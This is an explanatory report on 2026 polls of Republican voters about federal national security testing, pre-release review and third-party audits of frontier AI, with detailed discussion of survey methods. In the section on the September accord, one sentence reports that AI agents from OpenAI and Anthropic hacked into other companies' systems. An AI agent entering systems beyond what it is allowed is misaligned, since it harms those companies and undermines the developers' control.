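# Republican voters and frontier AI safeguards: what polls on national security testing and third-party audits have found

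## The proposals, the politics of 2026 and how the polls are made

During 2026 the Trump administration argued, partly in public, over whether the federal government should check powerful AI systems before companies release them, and several organizations polled Republican voters on the idea. The best-known survey comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for ARI on May 8–10. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 76% of them (a weighted 572 of 750) supported a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before public release. That includes 47% who strongly supported it and 30% who somewhat supported it, which add up to 77% because of rounding. Another 12% opposed the plan and 11% were not sure.

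What a figure like this shows about Republican voters is less clear. The pollsters began the question by telling respondents that President Trump was considering the plan, so some of the support may be for Trump rather than the plan. The question did not specify whether companies would have to submit their systems or what would happen to a system that failed. The idea had also been in the news for a few weeks at most. Interpreting the result therefore depends on what Washington was discussing that month and how the pollsters found and counted their respondents.

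### What the government or an auditor would check

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2026, the obvious example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted it in April to a vetted group of defensive partners, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes this episode as background to its survey. ARI's testing question used "advanced AI systems" instead of the specialist term "frontier," and respondents had to decide for themselves what that covered. Someone thinking of an everyday chatbot could have given the same answer as someone thinking of Mythos.

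*National security testing* means checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological or nuclear weapons, or similar threats. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does this by agreement with the companies. On May 5, three days before ARI's survey began, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent institute, NIST. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them.

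ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Few of the people who told pollsters they favored federal testing probably had this office in mind.

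*Pre-release review* is a broader term for any government check of a model before the public can use it, with or without the power to block release. Two company proposals from June 2026 differ on that power. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision, would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory. But CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, borrows from aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Both count as pre-release review, but a voter could easily favor one and dislike the other.

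A *third-party audit* is an examination of a company's models or safeguards by a body independent of the company. In an agreement of September 2026, for example, leading AI companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls were working. Such an audit can be much narrower than a security test, because the auditor might confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing whether the model would help with a cyberattack. Khan similarly argues that the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test compliance with the developer's own framework, and so would not show whether the developer's public reports were complete.

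### The White House changes course, partly

In early 2026 the administration still favored deregulating AI, and the best-known advocate of that policy was David Sacks, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing his science office to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state AI laws (The Daily Signal, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). In January Sacks warned that the country could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, 2026). He left the post in March after reaching the 130-day limit for special government employees and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026), and he kept a good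 deal of influence.

Mythos put this position in doubt, and within weeks of Anthropic's announcement officials were discussing a formal review of new models. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* dates the first news of a possible executive order to April. The New York Times reported on the plan on May 4. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) cites the Times as reporting that officials had described parts of it to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models might go through a process and reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Insurance Journal (2026) noted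 that it was still unclear whether companies would have to take part.

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a research organization concerned with marriage and family life, ran the first poll on May 7, and ARI began the second the next day. Respondents were judging a plan that had no published text and that people close to the president disagreed about. One item in ARI's questionnaire reflected this disagreement. It contrasted Sacks's line about letting the private sector "cook" with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise that things would "stay safe".

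The plan then shrank. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, saying he worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. In a critical opinion piece, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) points out that the leaked draft was already voluntary. Its strongest provision would have given the government 90 days' access to the most capable models before launch. Görgen also relays a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to Trump between the previous evening and that morning.

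Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The duties in it fall on federal agencies. They had 30 days to step up their own cyber defenses and form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses that method to determine what counts as a "covered frontier model".

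For AI developers the testing arrangements are optional. A developer may:

- ask the government whether a model meets that definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners.

Another clause bars using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said Sacks secured both the 30-day window and the voluntary framework, while others were pushing for mandatory testing.

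The order is narrower than the plan in ARI's question. Its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities but not biological or nuclear weapons, and its 30-day period ends when the model is released to selected partners, which may be well before the public can use it. But ARI asked about a plan that would "allow" the government to test, and a voluntary framework does allow it. We therefore can't tell from the 76% result whether those voters would see the June order as the plan they had supported.

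Pressure for something firmer grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' findings. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

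The accord is voluntary, so in early December 2026 both the testing and the auditing of frontier models still depended, at the federal level, on the companies' consent. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The accord came in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). On December 3, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets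 deadline for external auditor*.

### How a sample becomes a percentage

Pollsters usually publish a *topline*, which gives the wording and overall result for each question, and *crosstabs*, which break the results down by group, such as party or age. ARI surveyed only Republicans, so its topline is a Republican result. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed likely voters of every party, so its Republican figures come from crosstabs and are based on about 339 of its 1,007 respondents. The IFS article compares people who voted for Trump in 2024 with those who voted for Kamala Harris, which is a slightly different division from party.

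Before publishing results, the pollster *weights* the answers. No sample matches the population exactly, so people from underrepresented groups count for more than one person and people from overrepresented groups count for less. If voters without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 40% of respondents, each of them counts as 1.5 people (60 ÷ 40) and each graduate as about 0.67 (40 ÷ 60). AIPI weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks in the questionnaire. ARI's topline mentions demographic weights but doesn't list the targets.

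Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured, so recruitment matters. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. For a *probability-based panel*, the pollster invites people selected at random from the population, for instance from a list of postal addresses. This costs more, and many of those invited decline, but nobody can join uninvited. If people who join opt-in panels worry more or less about technology than others of the same age, education and vote, weighting on those three traits will not remove the difference.

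AIPI used opt-in panels from the Cint Exchange marketplace. Morning Consult and YouGov, the firm that IFS hired, ordinarily rely on opt-in respondents too, though neither ARI's topline nor the IFS article describes the recruitment. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word, and the results were close. That is decent evidence that AIPI's panels are no more skewed than YouGov's, but it cannot reveal a bias that both share.

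The *margin of error* is the range within which random sampling alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share giving a particular answer, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. With 750 respondents, 0.25 ÷ 750 is 0.000333, the square root of that is 0.0183, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. ARI's topline gives ±4, which may be the same number rounded up or may include a small allowance for weighting. For the 76% who supported testing, the formula gives 3.1 points, or a range of roughly 73% to 79%. Chance in the drawing of the sample is thus a poor explanation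 for a majority of that size.

Weighting widens the margin of error because a survey that relies heavily on a few scarce respondents is only as precise as a smaller survey. For AIPI's 1,007 respondents, the formula gives 3.1 points, but AIPI reports 4.2, the margin for a simple random sample of only about 540 people. The higher figure most likely includes an allowance for weighting, though the report does not explain it. For AIPI's roughly 339 Republicans, the formula gives 5.3 points, or about 7 if widened in the same proportion. Comparisons between polls are even less precise. When two surveys each have a margin of 4 points, the gap between them has to exceed about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

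The formula also assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not provide, so the published margin for these surveys is better read as a minimum. The margin does not cover the effect of the question itself, either. Across eight AIPI questions about federal oversight, support among all voters ranged from 59% to 78%. The proposals differed as well as the wording, but a 19-point spread is far larger than a margin of 4.2 points would suggest.

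### Who ran the surveys, and what they want

Three surveys carry most of the evidence on Republican opinion.

| Survey | Dates (2026) | Sample | Recruitment | Published margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, with Morning Consult | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Not stated | ±4 points |
| Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov | May 7 | 1,000 Americans; results given for voters | Not stated | None given |
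| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | Opt-in online panels | ±4.2 points |

ARI's sample leaves out leaners, people who call themselves independents but say they are closer to one party. IFS gives no margin of error. The standard formula gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people, which would be too small for IFS's results because voters are only part of its sample and Trump voters are a smaller part.

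All of the sponsors take part in the policy debate. In the week it published the survey, ARI sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory testing of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks, federal contracts conditional on passing security reviews, and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department. Rocco mentions the letter in the closing lines of *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, the press release that carried the results. According to the headline, Republicans back the White House's proposals, but ARI's own proposals went further than anything the White House had committed to.

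IFS opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. In its article on the May survey, it urges the administration to test AI systems for harm to children and families as well as for threats to national security. AIPI describes its work as independent research and polling. It endorses no particular bill in its report, but it consistently interprets its findings as a mandate for binding rules, under headings such as "Republicans want AI guardrails". AIPI wrote and ran its own questionnaire, while ARI and IFS each worked with an outside polling firm.

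A sponsor's aims influence which questions go into a survey and which answers reach the headline, though they do not make the numbers wrong. All three organizations had reason to welcome high support for safety testing. AIPI took the most visible precaution against slanted questions. Most of its policy questions made respondents choose between stated alternatives, and AIPI says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it. ARI's question on government testing named the president, described the plan and gave no argument against it.

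## Who counts as a Republican voter

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) survey, 76% of people who call themselves Republicans supported testing. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) instead reported on people who voted for Trump in 2024, 90% of whom supported safety vetting. Other pollsters use other definitions. These groups overlap heavily, so the important question is how much a result changes when a pollster switches from one definition to another.

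### Party, vote and movement

Pollsters usually ask whether someone is a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else, and then ask everyone who didn't choose Republican or Democrat which of the two parties they lean toward. People who choose a party only on the second question are called *leaners*, and ARI's survey left them out. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) reports that 28% of US adults called themselves Republicans in the first half of 2026 and another 15% leaned Republican, so including leaners makes the Republican group about 50% larger. Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, includes leaners because their views are much closer to those of the party they lean toward than to those of independents who lean the other way.

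ARI's topline lists all 750 respondents as "Rep (no lean)". The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked independents which way they leaned, but its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) keep leaners in the independent column, so AIPI's Republicans, like ARI's, exclude them. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, which surveys adults through a probability-based panel, counts leaners as members of the party they lean toward. This leaves 157 independents among the 1,320 respondents in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared with 305 among AIPI's 1,007.

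Small changes in how pollsters sort respondents by party can change the results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) classified 519 respondents to a February–March survey as Republicans and 115 as independents. When the center republished the same survey responses in August, it classified 510 as Republicans and 162 as independents. The share of Republicans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 35% in the first report and 38% in the second. On the economy, 27% expected a positive impact and 27% a negative one in the first report, compared with 25% and 30% in the second.

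In these polls, a *Trump voter* is anyone who reports having voted for Trump in 2024, whatever their party. In AIPI's sample, about nine in ten Republicans had voted for Trump, but only 68% of Trump voters called themselves Republicans, and 28% called themselves independents.

Trump's movement is called *MAGA*, after his slogan "Make America Great Again", and pollsters have no standard test for who belongs to it. Navigator Research's *Authoritarianism Under Trump* (2026), from a project led by two Democratic polling firms, counts Republicans as MAGA if they call themselves supporters of the movement, and as non-MAGA if they say no or are not sure. Politico's *Poll* (2026) divides Trump voters, rather than Republicans, into MAGA and non-MAGA. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asks whether people have a favorable view of MAGA, which they can have without belonging to it, and 72% of Republicans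 did. In a November 2025 Politico survey, 55% of Trump voters identified as MAGA, according to Particle.news' *Poll Finds MAGA-Non-MAGA Split in Trump's 2024 Coalition as Approval Slips*.

MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans differ widely on questions about Trump himself. Marquette found that 93% of Republicans favorable to MAGA approved of his performance as president, against 36% of other Republicans. The differences look smaller on AI. In the Politico poll, 42% of MAGA Trump voters and 51% of non-MAGA ones expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and the two groups also disagreed about racing China. Neither ARI's topline nor AIPI's crosstabs include a MAGA question, so they can't show whether MAGA supporters favor testing more or less than other Republicans.

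The share of registered voters who call themselves Republicans has also fallen, from 34% in 2024 to 28% in a May 2026 CNN poll conducted by SSRS. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the decline was concentrated among younger voters, men and white voters without college degrees. ARI was interviewing that same month, so its definition covered a smaller share of the electorate than it would have two years earlier. The size of that share is unclear, because an online survey in February for Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 37% of registered voters called themselves Republicans.

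### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

A poll of *adults* includes people who never vote and people who are not allowed to. *Registered voters* are those on the electoral rolls, but pollsters identify them in different ways. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) relies on people to say whether they are registered, while Fox News (2026) draws names at random from a national voter file. *Likely voters* are the people a pollster expects to vote, and each pollster has its own test for this.

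Marquette counts people as likely voters if they say they are certain to vote. Its May sample of 1,001 adults included 857 registered voters and 576 likely voters, and 59% of Republicans said they were certain to vote. Choosing between registered and likely voters can change the results a lot or hardly at all. In April, Democrats led the race for Congress by four points among Marquette's registered voters and by ten among its likely voters, but in May they led by one point in both groups.

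The AI surveys are vaguer about who counts as a voter. ARI's topline refers to "Republican voters" without stating whether they were registered or how Morning Consult checked. AIPI's crosstabs describe a sample of likely voters but don't give the criteria for being one. About 18% of AIPI's respondents did not report voting in 2024, and weighting reduced them to about 5% of the sample.

### An independent who voted for Trump

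A man who voted for Trump in 2024 might call himself an independent, dislike MAGA, and say he leans Republican if a pollster presses him.

| Poll | Groups it reports | Where he appears |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Republicans without leaners | Nowhere |
| AIPI | Republicans without leaners; Trump voters separately | With independents, and again with Trump voters |
| Institute for Family Studies | Trump voters | With Trump voters |
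| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Republicans with leaners | With Republicans |
| Politico | MAGA and non-MAGA Trump voters | With non-MAGA Trump voters |
| Navigator Research | MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans | With independents or non-MAGA Republicans |

Navigator's definition doesn't specify how it classifies leaners, so it could count a non-MAGA voter who leans Republican as either a Republican or an independent. On some questions, it combines independents with non-MAGA Republicans, so he would be in the same group either way. If he declined to lean toward a party, Annenberg would move him to its independents.

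AIPI interviewed 83 Trump voters who belonged to neither party. After weighting, 68% of them leaned Republican and 31% leaned toward neither side. The group is too small to support firm conclusions, since its margin of error is about 11 points before accounting for weighting and about 15 after.

### How much the definition changes the answer

AIPI's crosstabs allow a direct test, because they give results for Republicans and for Trump voters on identical questions in the same survey.

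| Position in AIPI's survey | Republicans (339) | Trump voters (368) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing | 65% | 61% | 4 |
| Support a formal safety review | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| Prefer required to voluntary review | 62% | 59% | 3 |
| Prefer government-led to company-led standards | 61% | 56% | 5 |
| Support a bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 71% | 1 |
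| Prefer mandatory guardrails to no regulation | 77% | 74% | 3 |

Republicans are slightly more favorable than Trump voters every time, by three points on average. Most of the people in the two columns are the same, so the difference must come mainly from Trump voters outside the party. On testing, if the 68% of Trump voters who are Republicans answer like other Republicans, they contribute about 44 points (0.68 × 65) to the 61% total. The other 32% must contribute the remaining 17 points, so about 53% of them support testing. This is a rough estimate because the group is small and its sampling error is large.

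Adding leaners would probably change the result even less. They make up about 10% of AIPI's weighted sample, compared with 34% for Republicans. AIPI doesn't report leaners' results separately, but if their support matches the 56% found among independents generally, support in the combined group would be about 63% instead of 65%.

These shifts are small compared with the differences between surveys. IFS found that 90% of Trump voters favored vetting, while AIPI found that 61% favored testing. Both figures describe people who voted for Trump in the same election, so the 29-point gap must come from something other than the definition, such as question wording or how each pollster found its respondents.

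### What 339 Republicans can and cannot show

For AIPI's 65% support for testing among Republicans, the standard margin-of-error formula gives

1.96 × √( 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 339 ) = 0.051, or about 5 points.

Multiplying that margin by 1.36, the weighting adjustment for AIPI's full sample, widens it to about 7 points, for a plausible range of 58% to 72%.

Statisticians call the square of that multiplier the *design effect*. Here it is about 1.85, so the 339 Republicans provide roughly as much information as a simple random sample of 183. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey. A few pollsters publish margins of error that already include this adjustment. The AP-NORC Center (2026) reports a margin of 5.9 points for the 412 Republicans and leaners in its May poll, where the simple formula would give 4.8.

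ARI avoided most of this problem by interviewing only Republicans, and its published margin of error is 4 points. A survey of all voters with AIPI's mix of parties would need about 2,200 interviews to reach 750 Republicans (750 ÷ 0.34). But because ARI interviewed no Democrats, its 76% can't be used to tell how Republican support for testing compares with Democratic support. Using Democrats from another poll doesn't help much, because that poll will have asked a different question.

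AIPI's poll allows a rough comparison of the two parties. It found 65% support for testing among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points after weighting, so the margin on the difference is about 10 points (the square root of 7² + 7²), slightly more than the nine-point gap. The poll is therefore weak evidence that Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, and somewhat better evidence that they were not much less supportive.

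### The make-up of ARI's sample

Readers can check ARI's sample against two Pew Research Center reports. *Changing Partisan Coalitions in a Politically Divided Nation* describes registered voters who are Republicans or lean that way, using surveys up to 2023. *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (2025) describes Trump voters whose turnout Pew confirmed in state records.

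| Group | ARI's sample | Republican and Republican-leaning voters (Pew) | Trump voters (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89%, including white Hispanics | 79%, excluding Hispanics | 78%, excluding Hispanics |
| Hispanic | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Aged 65 or over | 36% | 33% | Not given |
| No four-year degree | 56% | 65% | 67% |
| Urban | 26% | Not given | 13% |
| Rural | 24% | Not given | 36% |

The difference in race may come mostly from how the surveys counted Hispanic respondents. ARI recorded Hispanic ethnicity separately, so its 670 white respondents can include some or all of its 70 Hispanic ones. If all 70 are white, non-Hispanic whites make up 80% of the sample, almost exactly Pew's figure. The slight surplus of older people is also to be expected in a survey without leaners, since independents tend to be younger than Republicans.

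ARI's sample seems to have too many college graduates, who make up 44% of its respondents but 35% of Pew's Republican voters. Leaving out leaners doesn't easily explain the gap, because AIPI also leaves them out and 34% of its Republicans are graduates. ARI's sample also looks too urban, with twice the share of urban residents found among Trump voters, although the two organizations may have defined "urban" differently.

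The extra graduates probably raised the 76% only slightly. ARI's topline doesn't break down the answers by education, but AIPI's survey allows a rough estimate. Among all voters in that survey, 65% of graduates and 56% of people without a degree supported testing. With that 9-point gap, cutting the graduate share by 9 points would lower overall support by less than one point (0.09 × 9 = 0.8). Even a 20-point gap would lower it by less than two.

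## Government testing for national security risks

The poll questions cover at least three different powers, though headlines usually report that Republicans want the government to test AI. Officials could test a model and tell the developer what they found, run a formal review that advanced models go through before release, or delay a release because of what they found. Someone can favor testing without wanting to give officials a veto, as OpenAI's June blueprint does.

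The table shows what the government would do under each question. All the figures are for people who call themselves Republicans.

| Survey question | What the government would do | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, testing plan | Test advanced systems before public release | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| AIPI, safety testing | Test the most advanced models, working with the companies | 65% | 18% | 17% |
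| AIPI, formal review | Run a "more formal" safety review before release | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| AIPI, testing bill | Require companies to run safety tests before release | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| AIPI, CAISI law | Give its testing office a basis in law | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| ARI, delay | Delay a release after experts find a serious threat | 81% | 8% | 10% |

Neither the bill nor the CAISI law exactly matches any of the three powers. The companies would do the testing under the bill, and the CAISI question was about whether an existing office should outlast the current administration.

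### Concern about misuse and the plan to test

Americans for Responsible Innovation first asked respondents how worried they were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could turn advanced AI against Americans and do serious damage. Eighty-three percent were concerned, with 43% very concerned and 40% somewhat concerned. Another 15% had little or no concern, and 2% were not sure.

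Most people would find it hard to say they were unconcerned, because the question lists four kinds of enemy and asks about harm they *could* do without indicating how likely it is. Even slight worry is enough to answer "somewhat concerned". Still, other evidence suggests that people worry most about misuse. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults in September, and Brian O'Neill, an associate dean there, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. But 73% were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence, according to Claims Journal.

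ARI's second question introduced the plan that Trump was said to be considering, and 76% supported it while 12% opposed it. If Morning Consult asked the questions in the order the topline lists them, respondents had just been thinking about terrorists and hostile governments.

Four days after ARI's survey ended, Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, described competing versions of the plan. The New York Times had reported that the draft would require vetting of all frontier models before deployment. Mitchell's sources said the vetting would apply to companies seeking government contracts, and officials were considering making it optional even for them. ARI's wording fits any of these versions, so the 76% is good evidence that most Republicans were comfortable with federal experts examining models before launch, but it is not good evidence that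 they wanted to require companies to cooperate.

Only the voluntary version, in the June order, survived. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework for evaluating new models but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### Testing and review with the objections included

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described testing more fully and gave arguments on both sides in its *AI Toplines* (2026). It told respondents that the government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It also said that supporters believe testing would catch serious risks before powerful systems are widely available, while critics fear government influence over private companies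 and slower American development. Among Republicans, 65% supported testing and 18% opposed it. ARI's figure may have been higher partly because its question mentioned Trump and gave no counterargument.

This question is the closest match to what CAISI was doing in June, so a respondent who said yes was mostly approving of an existing practice. But its last line referred only to "government safety testing on AI models", without repeating that the tests were for national security or that they covered only the most advanced models. Someone who skimmed the introduction could have been answering about a much broader program.

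AIPI next asked about formal review, telling respondents that an order under discussion in the White House might set up "a more formal safety review process" for frontier models. Trump had already signed the narrower, voluntary order eight days before the survey began, so respondents were in effect judging a stronger policy than the one the White House had just adopted. Republicans supported formal review by 66% to 18%, almost the same result as for testing.

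The question didn't specify what would happen to a model that did badly in the review. The only hint that the government could keep products off the market was a clause in the objection, where opponents warned that officials might get "too much control over which AI products reach the public". Republicans were still no less supportive than they had been of testing alone, but that hint is too little to read the 66% as support for a veto.

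The most popular of these AIPI proposals among Republicans was a bill before Congress, which the question didn't name. It would require companies building the most powerful systems to test them for safety before release, including tests to ensure that bad actors could not turn them into weapons. Republicans supported it by 72% to 14%. The AI Policy Institute lists this result as "mandatory pre-release safety testing", which doesn't specify who would do the testing. As the question describes the bill, a company could comply without a federal official examining its model.

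Among all voters, 71% supported the bill and 59% supported government testing, a gap too large for chance to explain. Among Republicans, the gap was only seven points. Because the same people answered both questions, the margin of error for that gap depends on how many answered the two differently, which the crosstabs don't show. If a quarter of Republicans did, the margin would be about seven points after weighting, and the gap would be at the edge of what chance could explain.

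Voters may prefer to have companies do the work. Question order could also have affected the answers. If respondents saw the questions in numbered order, they answered 19 others about AI between the one on government testing and the one on the bill. Some of those mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control, which could have made a safety bill more attractive.

### Republicans, Democrats and age groups

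Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national security testing (65% to 56%), though the gap is small enough that it might be due to chance. Democrats were also more likely to oppose testing (28% to 18%). AIPI sees the difference as part of a pattern in which Republicans are more favorable when a question is about security or competitiveness. Republicans were also more likely to support export controls for AI software and hardware (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%).

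That explanation doesn't fit AIPI's other questions well. The bill was partly meant to stop bad actors from weaponizing AI, and the description of CAISI mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons. Yet the parties were tied at 72% on the bill and almost tied on CAISI, with 66% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats in favor. Another possible explanation is that some Democrats disliked the idea of the Trump administration running the tests, but the parties were only two points apart on the formal review question, which explicitly mentioned the White House. Neither explanation fits all four results, and chance may account for some of the differences. In all four, Republican support was no more than one point below Democratic support.

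Age made a larger difference than party. The following figures from AIPI cover voters of all parties.

| Proposal | Support, ages 18–34 | Support, ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing | 51% | 64% |
| Formal safety review | 44% | 74% |
| Bill requiring companies to test | 46% | 83% |
| Basis in law for CAISI | 41% | 78% |

Among voters under 35, 35% opposed formal review, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. AIPI didn't break down the age groups by party, so it's unclear whether young Republicans share these doubts. If they do, ARI's results depend heavily on older Republicans, because 36% of ARI's respondents were 65 or over and only 15% were under 35.

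### Authority to delay a release

ARI's tenth question asked about a stronger power. If national security experts determined that a new AI system was a serious cyber or biological threat, should the federal government be able to hold back its release "until those risks are addressed"? Eighty-one percent of the Republicans said yes, 8% said no and 10% were not sure.

In weighted counts, 609 respondents favored the authority to delay and 572 supported the testing plan, so at least 37 people, about 5% of the sample, favored the authority to delay without supporting the testing plan. It seems odd that delay was more popular, since it interferes much more with a company's business than testing does.

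The most likely explanation is that, in the question's scenario, experts have already found a threat and judged it serious, so respondents only have to decide whether the company may release the model anyway. Even someone suspicious of regulation can see the case for waiting. Testing, by contrast, might not produce a useful result. ARI's question about testing also described the plan as Trump's, which could have put off the minority of Republicans who dislike him.

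In a real case, the finding would probably be disputed. A company could argue that the danger appeared only because evaluators tested a version with the safeguards removed, or that a rival's model already offered similar help. The evaluators might also disagree among themselves. ARI's question doesn't specify whether the experts work for the government, who would decide that the developer had fixed the problem, or how long a delay could last. The 81% result shows support for acting on an agreed danger, but it doesn't measure how many Republicans would let officials hold up a model while they were still looking for one.

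An authority to delay might also be hard to use in practice, because experts have to examine a model, or at least get reliable information about it, before they can find a threat. Under the June order, developers can decline to provide access, so the government might never be able to use the authority on the companies that cooperate least. Voters who want the government to have this authority may also want compulsory testing, and most Republicans in AIPI's survey preferred required review to voluntary review. But ARI's question about delays doesn't show whether the same voters want both.

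Support for government authority may be weaker when the risk is disputed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,690 adults surveyed on June 18–19 supported giving the federal government the authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. This is close to ARI's result, and the question similarly assumes that the risk has been established. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

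The comparison is rough because Verasight may not have offered a "not sure" option on the blocking question. Its published answers on another proposal in the same set add up to 100% without one. If the blocking question had the same format, some of the 80% were probably undecided people who had to pick a side. Verasight's figures also cover adults of all parties, and Republicans may differ. Even so, a drop of about 30 points suggests that much of the support for delaying or blocking a model depends on first establishing that it is dangerous. Doubt about the danger won the companies little support, since more than twice as many people were unsure as sided with them.

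### A permanent testing office

CAISI exists by executive action, so a president can weaken or close it without asking Congress. AIPI explained this to respondents, described the office's work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, and asked whether Congress should pass a law authorizing it. AIPI told them that supporters want consistent testing "regardless of who is in office", while opponents expect unnecessary bureaucracy and too much government influence over the industry. Republicans supported authorization by 66% to 18%, and Trump voters by 64% to 16%.

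Few respondents are likely to have known of the office beforehand, so most were reacting to AIPI's description of it. That description was fairly flattering, and it presented the threat to CAISI as something a future administration might do. Republicans could have taken the question to be about protecting a Trump-era program from the next Democratic president. By November, under the same Trump administration, the office had been renamed and still had no permanent leader. Republicans might answer differently if a poll described those changes, though it's hard to guess in which direction.

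Authorizing CAISI would also leave its powers undecided. Congress could make the office permanent and keep testing voluntary, or use the same law to require companies to submit their models. AIPI's question mentioned only making the office permanent.

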